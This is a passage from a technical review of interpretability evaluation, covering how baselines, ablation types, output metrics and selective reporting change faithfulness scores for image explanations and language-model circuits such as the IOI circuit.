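On the film reviews, comprehensiveness for explanations based on attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the explanations did not change and the classifier's accuracy measure on real reviews stayed at 92.4. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 of LIME, the best unmodified method. The modification was less well hidden on two of the five datasets, where the accuracy measure fell by up to 1.5 points.

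Two models can therefore agree on real reviews and still receive very different faithfulness scores for the same highlighted words. The experiment shows that the score depends on behaviour the explanation was never supposed to describe. Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary networks behave this way.

Training on damaged inputs is a common remedy, and Hsia and colleagues tested one version, EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate evaluator network trained on randomly masked texts. They gave the evaluator ten words per review, chosen only because those words often accompany the predicted label. The evaluator was 83.7 per cent accurate, close enough to the original 92.5 per cent to pass their test for a legitimate explanation. Words chosen without looking inside the classifier still scored well, even though the evaluator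 had been trained on masked inputs. Retraining the classifier itself has another drawback, because the retrained network is no longer the one that needed explaining.

### Searching the settings for a winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues asked how much an author could gain by choosing the settings deliberately. They wrote the search as two optimisation problems, in which A* is the set of acceptable values for a setting a. In intra-manipulation the author looks for the value that gives one method its best score:

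maximise F(f, x, e, a, b, c) over a in A*

In inter-manipulation the author wants a favoured method m to do well against its rivals m′:

maximise F(f, x, e_m, a, b, c) − Σ F(f, x, e_m′, a, b, c) over a in A*

Both formulas assume that a high score is good, so the signs reverse for a deletion curve. Both also extend to several settings at once. For each dataset the search covered 18 combinations of group size, baseline (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blurring) and normalisation, few enough to try them all. LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP competed on four datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) and ImageNet. The winners were as follows:

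| Dataset | Starting setup | Search favouring LRP | Search favouring Saliency | Search favouring KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

As the digit example showed, switching from uniform noise to blurring alone put LRP ahead of Saliency on MNIST. On PneumoniaMNIST, any of the three methods could come first. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed first in all three searches. Overall, only three of the eight attempts to change the original winner succeeded.

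A search can help a losing method without making it win. On ImageNet, searching for settings that favoured KernelSHAP narrowed the gap between first and last place from 4.68 to 0.72. An author could then write that the new method performs about as well as the best existing one.

Saliency and KernelSHAP nearly tied on PneumoniaMNIST. Saliency won its own search by 19.61 to 19.99, and KernelSHAP won its own by 19.55 to 19.95. The study used 500 images for this dataset and reported no margins of error for these scores, so a new draw of noise might reverse the two methods' order. LRP's fall is harder to attribute to noise, because it led in the starting setup and finished more than five points behind both rivals in these two searches.

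### How much of the improvement is a change of scale

The single-method searches produced larger changes. Saliency's score on PneumoniaMNIST fell from 23.28 to 4.23, a drop of 82 per cent, and LRP's on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Wickstrøm and colleagues report improvements of up to 130 per cent, which can't be an ordinary percentage decrease, since a positive area can't fall by more than 100 per cent without going below zero.

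Part of it comes from the units. Prediction scores in Wickstrøm and colleagues' example curves run from 0 to 1, so an average over the steps could not exceed 1. Other papers report deletion scores on that scale. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), for instance, gives 0.411 for RISE on ImageNet. Areas of 20 to 25 mean that the study added up the curve without dividing by its length. Joining 28 points, spaced one unit apart, with straight lines gives 27 intervals and a maximum area of 27. Groups of 56 pixels give 14 points and a maximum of 13, while groups of 14 pixels give 56 points and a maximum of 55.

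The tables don't state which settings each search picked, but on MNIST the arithmetic gives them away. Dividing each area by the presumed number of intervals yields the average height of the curve:

| Method | Search favouring KernelSHAP (÷ 13) | Starting setup (÷ 27) | Search favouring Saliency (÷ 55) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 12.07 → 0.93 | 25.19 → 0.93 | 51.41 → 0.93 |
| Saliency | 9.72 → 0.75 | 20.23 → 0.75 | 41.57 → 0.76 |
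| KernelSHAP | 11.53 → 0.89 | 23.94 → 0.89 | 49.25 → 0.90 |

Both searches apparently kept the uniform noise and changed only the group size, which doubled or halved the printed numbers but barely changed the heights of the curves. Five of the study's twelve comparative results fit this pattern to within one per cent. Saliency's lead over LRP on MNIST grew from about 5 points to about 10, which a reader who didn't know the number of steps would mistake for a stronger result.

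The same correction shrinks the single-method improvements but doesn't eliminate them. The lowest areas almost certainly come from the shortest curves. On that assumption, LRP's average height on MNIST fell from 0.93 to 0.60, a drop of 35 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in the raw scores. Saliency's average height on PneumoniaMNIST fell by 62 per cent. The correction doesn't affect the rank reversals, because within one setting every method has the same number of steps, and dividing all the scores by the same number can't change their order.

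The average height of 0.93 is also odd, because it means the output stayed near its maximum for most of the time while a digit turned into noise. The study says it recorded the classifier's output but doesn't specify for which class. If it recorded the confidence in whichever digit currently scored highest, a network that confidently mistakes noise for an 8 would produce curves like these, and the areas would be weak evidence about the original prediction.

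There are smaller faults in the tables:

- KernelSHAP's starting score on FashionMNIST is 18.28 in one table and 21.45 in three others. The first is probably right, because it matches the height of the curve after the search and the second doesn't.
- The printed formula for inter-manipulation doesn't reproduce the results. With its signs reversed, it would choose for Saliency on PneumoniaMNIST a setting in which Saliency came last. The reported results fit a different rule, which adds up the favoured method's leads over its two rivals.
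- On ImageNet, Saliency is first in the starting setup and in all three searches, but worst in its average rank over all 18 settings. An average that low requires some settings in which Saliency came last. LRP or KernelSHAP must have won those, and the search on the winner's behalf should have found one.

The ImageNet conflict matters most, because it means Saliency's lead there may be less secure than it looks. None of these faults affects the two MNIST results with noise and blur, which need no search.

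### Larger comparisons of baselines

Stassin and colleagues tested how the choice of baseline affects the ranking of nine methods and three dummy methods, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one network. They replaced pixels with black, white, or one of two kinds of random value, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree. For the pixel-by-pixel deletion curve, τ was sometimes below 0.2. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.2 means that about 26 pairs change order when the baseline changes.

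One metric, Selectivity, kept its τ above 0.85 across all four baselines. It deletes square patches instead of single pixels. This is probably because deleting a patch destroys the local shape whatever colour fills it, whereas deleting scattered pixels leaves the shape visible, and most of the damage comes from the fill colour. If so, group size and baseline interact, and an author can't judge either alone.

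The baseline also affected whether metrics agreed. Between the deletion curve and a metric that restores features in order of importance, τ was −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with one of the random baselines. Some of the disagreement between metrics therefore comes from their baselines. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several baselines for a fair comparison.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to find out why rankings change. Their opening example has three methods and four setups:

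| Replacement | Most influential first | Least influential first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content from a random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Content painted in by a diffusion model | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |

Changing the replacement moves Integrated Gradients from first to last, and changing the removal order as well moves it back.

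Their measure of a replacement strategy, the R-OMS score, does not use explanations. They remove image patches in random order, track the probability of the original class, and take the area under that curve. A high score means that the network can still use what remains of the image, while a low one means that the probability falls quickly whichever patches the researcher removes. The type of filling caused most of the variation in this score, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

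Two ResNet50 models differed only in their training. One quickly lost confidence when patches were replaced with the average colour, while the other still recognised heavily covered images because it had learned in training to ignore blank patches. Whether a baseline is out-of-distribution therefore depends on the model as well as the image, so a person can't tell just by looking at the image.

Blücher and colleagues combine the two removal orders into one score, the symmetric relevance gain, which measures the distance between the two curves. A harsh replacement lowers both curves and a gentle one keeps both high, so the distance between them depends less on the replacement than either curve does alone. The combined score ranked the methods consistently across 40 replacement strategies.

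An author who adopts this score loses much of the freedom to pick a convenient baseline. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, because 40 strategies could produce the same wrong order, and without ground truth nobody would know. The score also averages two tests that may concern different claims, as the CIFAR-10 reversal suggested. That average isn't useful to someone who only wants to know which pixels the network needs.

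### Ruling settings out on principle

A defender of faithfulness scores can reply that much of this freedom is illusory, because some settings are mistakes. One is using zero as the baseline for an image with a black background. Another is filling each segment of an image with that segment's average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested eight colouring schemes and found that this one hid less information from the network than any single fixed colour did. It hid even less when the image was divided into many small segments, because these are already nearly uniform in colour. A reviewer could reject such settings without knowing which method they favour.

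The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain the MNIST reversal, because Wickstrøm and colleagues' 18 settings did not include the zero baseline. The results also give little support for excluding blurring on the grounds that a lightly blurred digit is still legible. If blurring had hidden too little, the curves should have stayed higher than under noise. The areas under the curves, divided by 27, did rise for Saliency and KernelSHAP, to 0.85 and 0.92, but fell for LRP, from 0.93 to 0.72.

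A more ambitious principle is to allow only replacements that look real. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Prediction Difference Analysis, which averages over the values a missing feature could plausibly take given the rest of the input. This keeps the inputs realistic but requires a model of those plausible values. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill the gaps in microscope images of tissue for the same reason. But realistic replacements can hide a feature's importance. If the filling model restores the missing bar of a seven from its stem, the network's output won't change, even if the network relied entirely on the bar. Researchers also have to choose the filling model, which adds another setting.

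Realism is not the only defensible principle for choosing a replacement. Blücher and colleagues describe two principles. A replacement can depend on the rest of the image, which gives the prediction the network would make from the remaining features alone, or it can deliberately ignore the rest, which breaks the link between features and allows a causal reading. Their diffusion filling follows the first principle and their training-image filling follows the second. Integrated Gradients is at opposite ends of the ranking under these two replacements.

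## Choosing the ablation when a circuit is tested

Removing part of a language model raises the same problem as removing pixels from an image, because the researcher has to put something in its place. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Miller and colleagues write the ablated model as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside the circuit C

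where M is the full model, x is the prompt and ã is the replacement value.

The "John and Mary" task has the name indirect object identification (IOI). A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before it converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference between the two names by the full model's:

recovery = 100 × [F(Mary) − F(John)] / [M(Mary) − M(John)]

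At 100 per cent, the circuit separates the names as strongly as the full model does. A negative result means the circuit rates "John" as the more likely name. A result above 100 per cent is also a failure, because the circuit separates the names more strongly than the model it should reproduce.

### Six choices inside one ablation

The researcher has to decide how finely to divide the model. Wang and colleagues divided GPT-2 into attention heads. Others have used whole layers, single neurons, or sparse features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts.

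Researchers also choose what to ablate. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that all later components take as input. Node ablation overwrites a component's output for all later components. Edge ablation overwrites it for only one of them and so disturbs less of the model. Branch ablation isolates a single route from input to output, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so there are often too many to test.

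A circuit of connections can look much better if the researcher tests it by ablating whole components instead of individual connections. Suppose a circuit includes head A only because of its connection to head B. A test that leaves A intact also preserves A's connections to everything else. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures this effect in five Pythia language models, for circuits that copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues think researchers should test a circuit of connections by ablating connections, and should test a circuit with specified word positions at those positions. For the other choices, they write, there often isn't a clearly correct option.

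One such choice is the value that replaces a component's activation. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Some researchers instead add random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. Miller and colleagues consider two other values more principled. Resample ablation uses the activation from a different prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and mean ablation uses the average over many such prompts. Both preserve what the prompts have in common and delete only what varies. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so mean ablation keeps the information that a name comes next but removes the information about which name, while zero ablation removes both.

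A circuit may also include a head only at some word positions, such as the second "John". The researcher can ablate that head at all the other positions or leave it intact everywhere.

The remaining two choices, direction and set, combine into four tests. A clean prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt is a similar one with a different answer or no particular answer.

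| Prompt | What the researcher replaces | Expected result for a good circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

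The second and third tests both check whether the circuit is enough for the behaviour, but the third is stricter because the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. In the second, a researcher puts clean values into a corrupted run, and the signal can then also travel through connections outside the circuit.

The direction also matters when a researcher is still searching for the circuit by replacing one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that needs input from both A and B. Damaging any of the three breaks the behaviour, so a search by damage finds them all. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so a search by restoration finds only C. If C needs only one of the two inputs, the results swap, because restoring either A or B is enough and damaging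 one leaves C with the other.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same methodology. Six took replacement values from other prompts, and only the IOI study used means. It can also be hard to reconstruct a method after publication. Miller and colleagues' table lists one of the seven, on a circuit that completes Python documentation, as restoring the circuit, but in their appendix they write that the study ablated everything outside the circuit.

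### What to measure at the output

Researchers can score the same ablated run in several ways:

- **Logit difference** compares the raw scores of the correct and an incorrect word.
- **Probability** uses only the model's probability for the correct word.
- **KL divergence** measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next words lie from the full model's.
- **Top-k accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the correct word is among the k highest-scoring words.

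Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can change the logit difference by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. Its effect on the probability depends on where the probability starts, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. This problem is worse with accuracy, which may not change when a head helps considerably, but may change fully when another head tips the answer. Logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises the logits for "John" and "Mary" equally, which is useful if the researcher wants to know only how the model chooses between them.

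Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that using probability as the metric can miss parts of a circuit. The IOI circuit contains two heads that work against the correct name. To detect them, Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 on a corrupted prompt, restored one head at a time, and looked for effects more than two standard deviations from the average. Restoring a harmful head should lower the probability of the correct name. But this probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it could fall by at most 0.03, barely more than the 0.027 needed for detection. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. Logit difference has no such lower limit and revealed both. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, too low for this metric to detect either head.

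Logit difference rises when the correct name's logit rises or the incorrect name's falls, so a change that only damages the model can look like an improvement. It can also hide missing parts of a circuit. For example, if helpful heads add 6 points to the full model's logit difference and harmful heads subtract 2, the result is 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also reaches 4, a recovery of 100 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. KL divergence counts any deviation from the full model's output as an error, in either direction, so it helps if the contributions balance on some prompts but not on others. It doesn't help on a prompt where the circuit and the full model give the same output.

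They advise computing many metrics, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one result. They also expect the choice of metric to matter less when a researcher is confirming a finished circuit, because all the metrics should then agree. This holds for a circuit that reproduces the model almost perfectly, but a partial circuit whose errors cancel on average can have a perfect mean logit difference and a poor KL divergence.

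The formula contains a further choice, the zero point. Wang and colleagues divided by the full model's score alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* first subtracts the score of a model in which everything has been ablated:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the output metric, and ∅ is the empty circuit. If the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 75 per cent. If the empty circuit scores 1, the second formula gives 67 per cent. If the replacement values come from prompts in which John and Mary have swapped roles, the empty circuit may score −4, and the second formula then gives 87.5 per cent for a circuit that still scores 3.

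Miller and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated everything, the model was right about a third of the time, which is about chance. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 per cent under this second ablation. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to isolate a complete circuit.

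### The "John and Mary" circuit under other settings

Wang and colleagues measured a recovery of 87 per cent when they tested the IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole heads and taking word positions into account. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings, using their code library AutoCircuit.

Ablating connections instead of heads raised the scores substantially. When word positions were also specified, the median was well over 100 per cent, even though this combination best represents the original hypothesis. Ignoring positions lowered the scores. Resampling instead of using means also lowered them, but the difference was statistically significant only when heads were ablated. Some combinations gave results below 0 per cent. Miller and colleagues write that such scores would have given the discoverers much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include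 different connections.

The choice of prompts also affected the score. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"). The score rose steadily as the replacement values were averaged over more prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per sentence template.

The effects of averaging and resampling probably have the same cause. Averaging over one prompt is the same as resampling, and an average over seven prompts still contains traces of the particular names in those prompts. These traces can interfere with the rest of the model, and they fade as the number of prompts grows. If this is right, an author who used few prompts would have underestimated the circuit's performance, and using more would correct that error without changing what is being tested.

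Even the order of two arithmetical steps changes the result. Take two prompts with these logit differences:

| | Full model | Ablated model | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | |

Dividing the means gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Averaging the two percentages gives 137.5 per cent. Dividing the means weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference on that prompt, so prompt 1 counts four times as much as prompt 2, whereas averaging the percentages counts them equally. Both methods are reasonable, and a paper could report either result as "average recovery". Wang and colleagues divided the means for their circuit. When Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead, the circuit scored substantially higher.

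The circuit did not reproduce the model on either prompt, but neither average shows this. On the real IOI prompts, the middle half of the recoveries spanned up to 50 percentage points, and several outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Outliers that large can arise when the full model barely prefers either name. For example, if the full-model difference is 0.01 and the circuit difference is 2, the recovery is 20,000 per cent. The outliers are therefore partly a fault of the formula, but the wide middle range is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

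As with the IOI circuit, the Python documentation circuit's scores depended on whether heads or connections were ablated. When connections were ablated, the circuit scored significantly better with mean ablation than with resampling. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads. Miller and colleagues write that the discoverers might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had replaced connections with means. Mahale has since tested seven kinds of ablation in combination with other choices on the IOI task.

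### A known program with two correct circuits

Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, but researchers can also compare ablation settings on models whose mechanism is known. Tracr makes such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, which then runs the program exactly.

One such program, X-Proportion, reports at each position what share of the characters so far are an "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, matters only because it carries each character's position. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones from another input, so nothing changes and a researcher can leave the connection out. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit has to include the connection.

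Conmy and colleagues had used this model and a second compiled program to test three automated circuit-discovery methods. The methods used resampling or an approximation of it, but the answer key contained the connections that zero ablation requires. None of the methods fully recovered that key. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on connections, as the third already did, and compared all three with a key based on resampling. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly on both programs.

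A new discovery method could therefore look flawed or perfect depending on which answer key its developers choose. Ground truth is available, since everyone can inspect the program and agree on what the connection does, but people can still disagree about whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Two tiny compiled programs can't show how often the same ambiguity arises in trained models, although trained models commonly contain information that stays constant across prompts, such as the expectation that a name comes next in every IOI prompt.

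### Recommended defaults

One response to having so many options is to agree on good defaults. Zhang and Nanda compared two common ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds large random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". In both cases, the researcher then restores parts of the model and checks whether the original answer returns.

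Earlier work that used noise as the ablation had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using both noise and word replacement. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from word replacement, which hardly stood out. They don't claim that the noise result is an illusion, and word replacement gave the sharper peak for some arithmetic tasks in another model.

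On the IOI task, the two corruptions detected different heads. With probability as the metric, replacement detected one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, and noise detected none. Noise detected one of the two heads that respond to the repeated name, and replacement detected neither. Noise also made a third, less clear-cut head of this kind look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

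Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states it never reached in training, and looked for signs of this inside it. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads put 58 per cent of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the repeated name preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, whereas noise split the attention almost evenly between the two names, 26 per cent to 21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that largely determine what the name-copying heads do brought back the full logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, but it is better than a comparison of scores alone because it identifies a mechanism that noise disrupts and name replacement leaves working.

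They recommend word replacement with logit difference, and noise only where no suitable replacement exists. This default can exclude a poor method, but researchers still have to choose what the replacement changes, and that choice affects the result. Replacing the second "John" missed most of the name-copying heads, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three under almost every technique. The results differ because a corrupted prompt locates only the components that respond to what it changes, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", changing the landmark to the Louvre locates the recall of the fact, while translating the sentence into Italian locates the parts that represent the language.

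### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson try to remove the choice of replacement value by deriving it from the question of how well the model could have performed the task without the component. Overwriting an activation can lower performance in two ways. *Deletion* removes information that later components need. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. In their view, only deletion reflects the component's importance, so a good ablation should cause as little spoofing as possible.

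They therefore replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))]

M_A(x, a) is the model's output when component A has the fixed value a, and L measures how far that output is from the full model's. There is no formula for a*, so gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, starts from the mean and improves it step by step.

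No ablation that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant, a*. Zero and mean ablation both insert constants, so neither can do better. Resampling inserts a value from a randomly chosen prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, none of which is lower than the loss from a*. All of these ablations delete everything specific to the prompt, so any gap between another ablation's loss and the loss from a* must be due to spoofing.

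On the IOI task, the median GPT-2 component's loss under optimal ablation was only 11.1 per cent of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. If Li and Janson's interpretation is correct, most of the loss under the older ablations came from the disturbance they caused.

Li and Janson also applied optimal ablation to whole circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit an automated search found at the same size as Wang and colleagues' had a loss only 29 per cent lower. Under the other ablations they tested, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson argue that careful researchers probably found the important components by hand, so an ablation under which their circuit is nearly optimal is the better measure. This reasoning is weak because it uses the circuit to validate the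 test that is supposed to validate the circuit. The fitted constants might also help poor circuits more than good ones, which would narrow the gap without proving that the hand-made circuit was right.

The mathematical result is sound, but it applies only to the question Li and Janson started from. The best constant for IOI prompts can still carry the information that a name comes next, because a name comes next in all of them. A researcher who wants to explain how the model comes to predict a name would need a broader set of prompts and a different constant. Papers also fit the constants differently. Li and Janson fit them to the full model's outputs and adjust them together with the circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, uses the ordinary language-modelling loss and computes the constants before the search begins.

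### Making the ablation part of the question

Miller and colleagues conclude that no ablation is correct in general, because the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, while one who takes that decision as given and wants to know how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation. A faithfulness score is therefore incomplete without a stated ablation.

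Later work has adopted this view. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, follows the principle that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task, so it uses one corruption that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a "patching setting" that specifies which activations to replace and where the new values come from.

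The view that different settings test different questions explains the compiled program well, but it can't explain every difference between settings. Averaging over too few prompts doesn't change the task; it only makes the estimate of the mean poor. Zero ablation can also lead to the wrong circuit. In the worst of the ten known-circuit models that Geng and colleagues studied, it usually gave a better score to a circuit that matched the model's answers far less often than the true circuit did. If using zeros had only changed the question, the higher-scoring circuit should have been good at something, and nothing in that experiment suggests what. An author who defends an unusual ablation as a test of a different question should therefore be able to say what that question is.

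Naming the ablation may not be enough to specify what is being tested. In the IOI re-test, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained with most of their weights set to zero, reports the opposite. Copying activations from other prompts made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, so the researchers chose mean ablation, which led to more complete circuits. The results probably differ because the averages came from different text. Miller and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same structure as the test prompts, which preserves a lot of useful information outside the circuit. An average over general training text preserves much less and makes the test harder, though both methods are called "mean ablation". The sparse-model circuits still fell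 short under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference.

Many authors now repeat their main test with a second ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of heads lowered accuracy on this task to 0 per cent and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100 per cent, whether the ablation used zeros, means or values specific to each prompt. A strong effect can therefore survive a change of ablation, but accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so smaller differences between the three ablations would not have been visible.

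*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, found less agreement. Switching from mean to zero ablation made faithfulness more variable. For one Llama model, a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" had the highest faithfulness on several languages, yet removing those heads did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the remaining heads may have helped by removing interference. A test that only keeps the selected heads would have favoured the wrong set, and the researchers found the conflict because they also tried removing the selected heads.

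### When the model compensates

All these tests are reliable only if the rest of the model stays the same when a component is ablated, and often it doesn't. If a researcher ablates one of the name-copying heads in the IOI circuit, backup heads that normally contribute little take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups make up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. An important head can therefore look unimportant whichever replacement value the researcher chooses.

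*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) connects this self-repair to the choice of ablation value. It treats zero, mean and resample ablation as doses on one scale, where the data determine the dose each prompt receives. If that is right, two papers that ablate the same head with different values may have given it different doses, and their results could differ even if they address the same question. A researcher could check this by varying the dose and measuring the response at each dose.

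Changing the ablation procedure may help more than finding the right replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 by how likely they are to be backups on the IOI task. It scores a ranking by the chance that a real backup is placed above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with means. A conditional ranking, which tests heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four values. Even the lowest conditional score was well above the highest single-ablation score, though this is only one task in one small model.

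## How choosing among variants produces a favourable report

A paper usually reports results for only one or a few of many defensible variants. This introduces no bias on average if the choice is unrelated to the scores, but if the scores influence it, the reported result will tend to overstate how well the method performs. Simple probability gives an idea of the size of this overstatement.

### The odds of coming first somewhere

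Suppose that four explanation methods are equally good and that an author ranks them with six metrics. Each method then has a one in four chance of coming first on any one metric. If the metrics are independent, so that winning on one doesn't make winning on another more likely, a given method misses first place on all six with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18 per cent. The chance that it comes first at least once is therefore

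1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82

An author who proposes one of the four and prints only a metric it wins can claim first place 82 per cent of the time. If the six metrics always agree, running all of them is the same as running one, and the chance is 25 per cent. Partial agreement gives values in between:

| How the six metrics behave | Chance of at least one first place |
| --- | --- |
| All six always agree | 25% |
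| Two groups of three, with full agreement inside each group | 44% |
| Three pairs, with full agreement inside each pair | 58% |
| All six are independent | 82% |

Real metrics usually fall between full agreement and independence because they share some of their parts. Two deletion metrics that remove the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the baseline value that replaces them will often rank the same method first. Agreement also depends on the method being ranked. Klein and colleagues found that metrics usually agreed on KernelSHAP's rank but seldom on occlusion's.

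The chance can exceed 82 per cent when metrics tend to give opposite results, as the two removal orders did on CIFAR-10, because a method that loses on one then has a better than average chance of winning on the other. More variants also raise the chance, which would reach 99.4 per cent with 18 independent ones. Wickstrøm and colleagues searched 18 settings, but only three of their eight attempts to change the winner succeeded, evidently because either the settings largely agreed or the methods were not equally good.

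Choosing the metric after seeing the results also makes a first place weaker evidence that a method is better. For example, a better method might win on each independent metric 60 per cent of the time, while a method that is one of four equals wins 25 per cent of the time. If the author fixes one metric in advance, the better method is 2.4 times as likely to win (0.60 / 0.25). If the author can choose which of six metrics to report, the better method wins on at least one 99.6 per cent of the time and the ordinary method 82 per cent, a ratio of only 1.2, so a reader learns very little from the win.

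### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the most favourable metric raises a method's score as well as its rank. Suppose a method's true faithfulness is 70 on some common scale, and six metrics each measure it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A metric chosen in advance would give 70 on average. The highest of the six would average 76.3, because the highest score usually has a positive error. An equally good rival still averages 70 on the chosen metric. If the author instead picks the metric with the largest lead over that rival, the expected lead is about 9 points, although the two methods are equal. Correlated errors reduce the effect. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest score averages 74.5.

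This calculation treats the metrics as noisy measures of one quantity. If they test different claims, the exaggeration comes from presenting the best score as a measure of faithfulness in general.

Noise produces the same bias even when the metric stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that circuit research relies on unstable single estimates, which can lead to overconfident claims about a model's internal mechanisms. A researcher who runs an unstable circuit search several times and keeps the best run will overstate the circuit's faithfulness.

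### The false-positive simulation in psychology

Simmons and colleagues made the best-known calculation of this kind, for significance tests. Psychologists conventionally call a difference between two groups significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance no more than 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who runs a single planned test should therefore get a false positive in 5 per cent of cases where no real effect exists.

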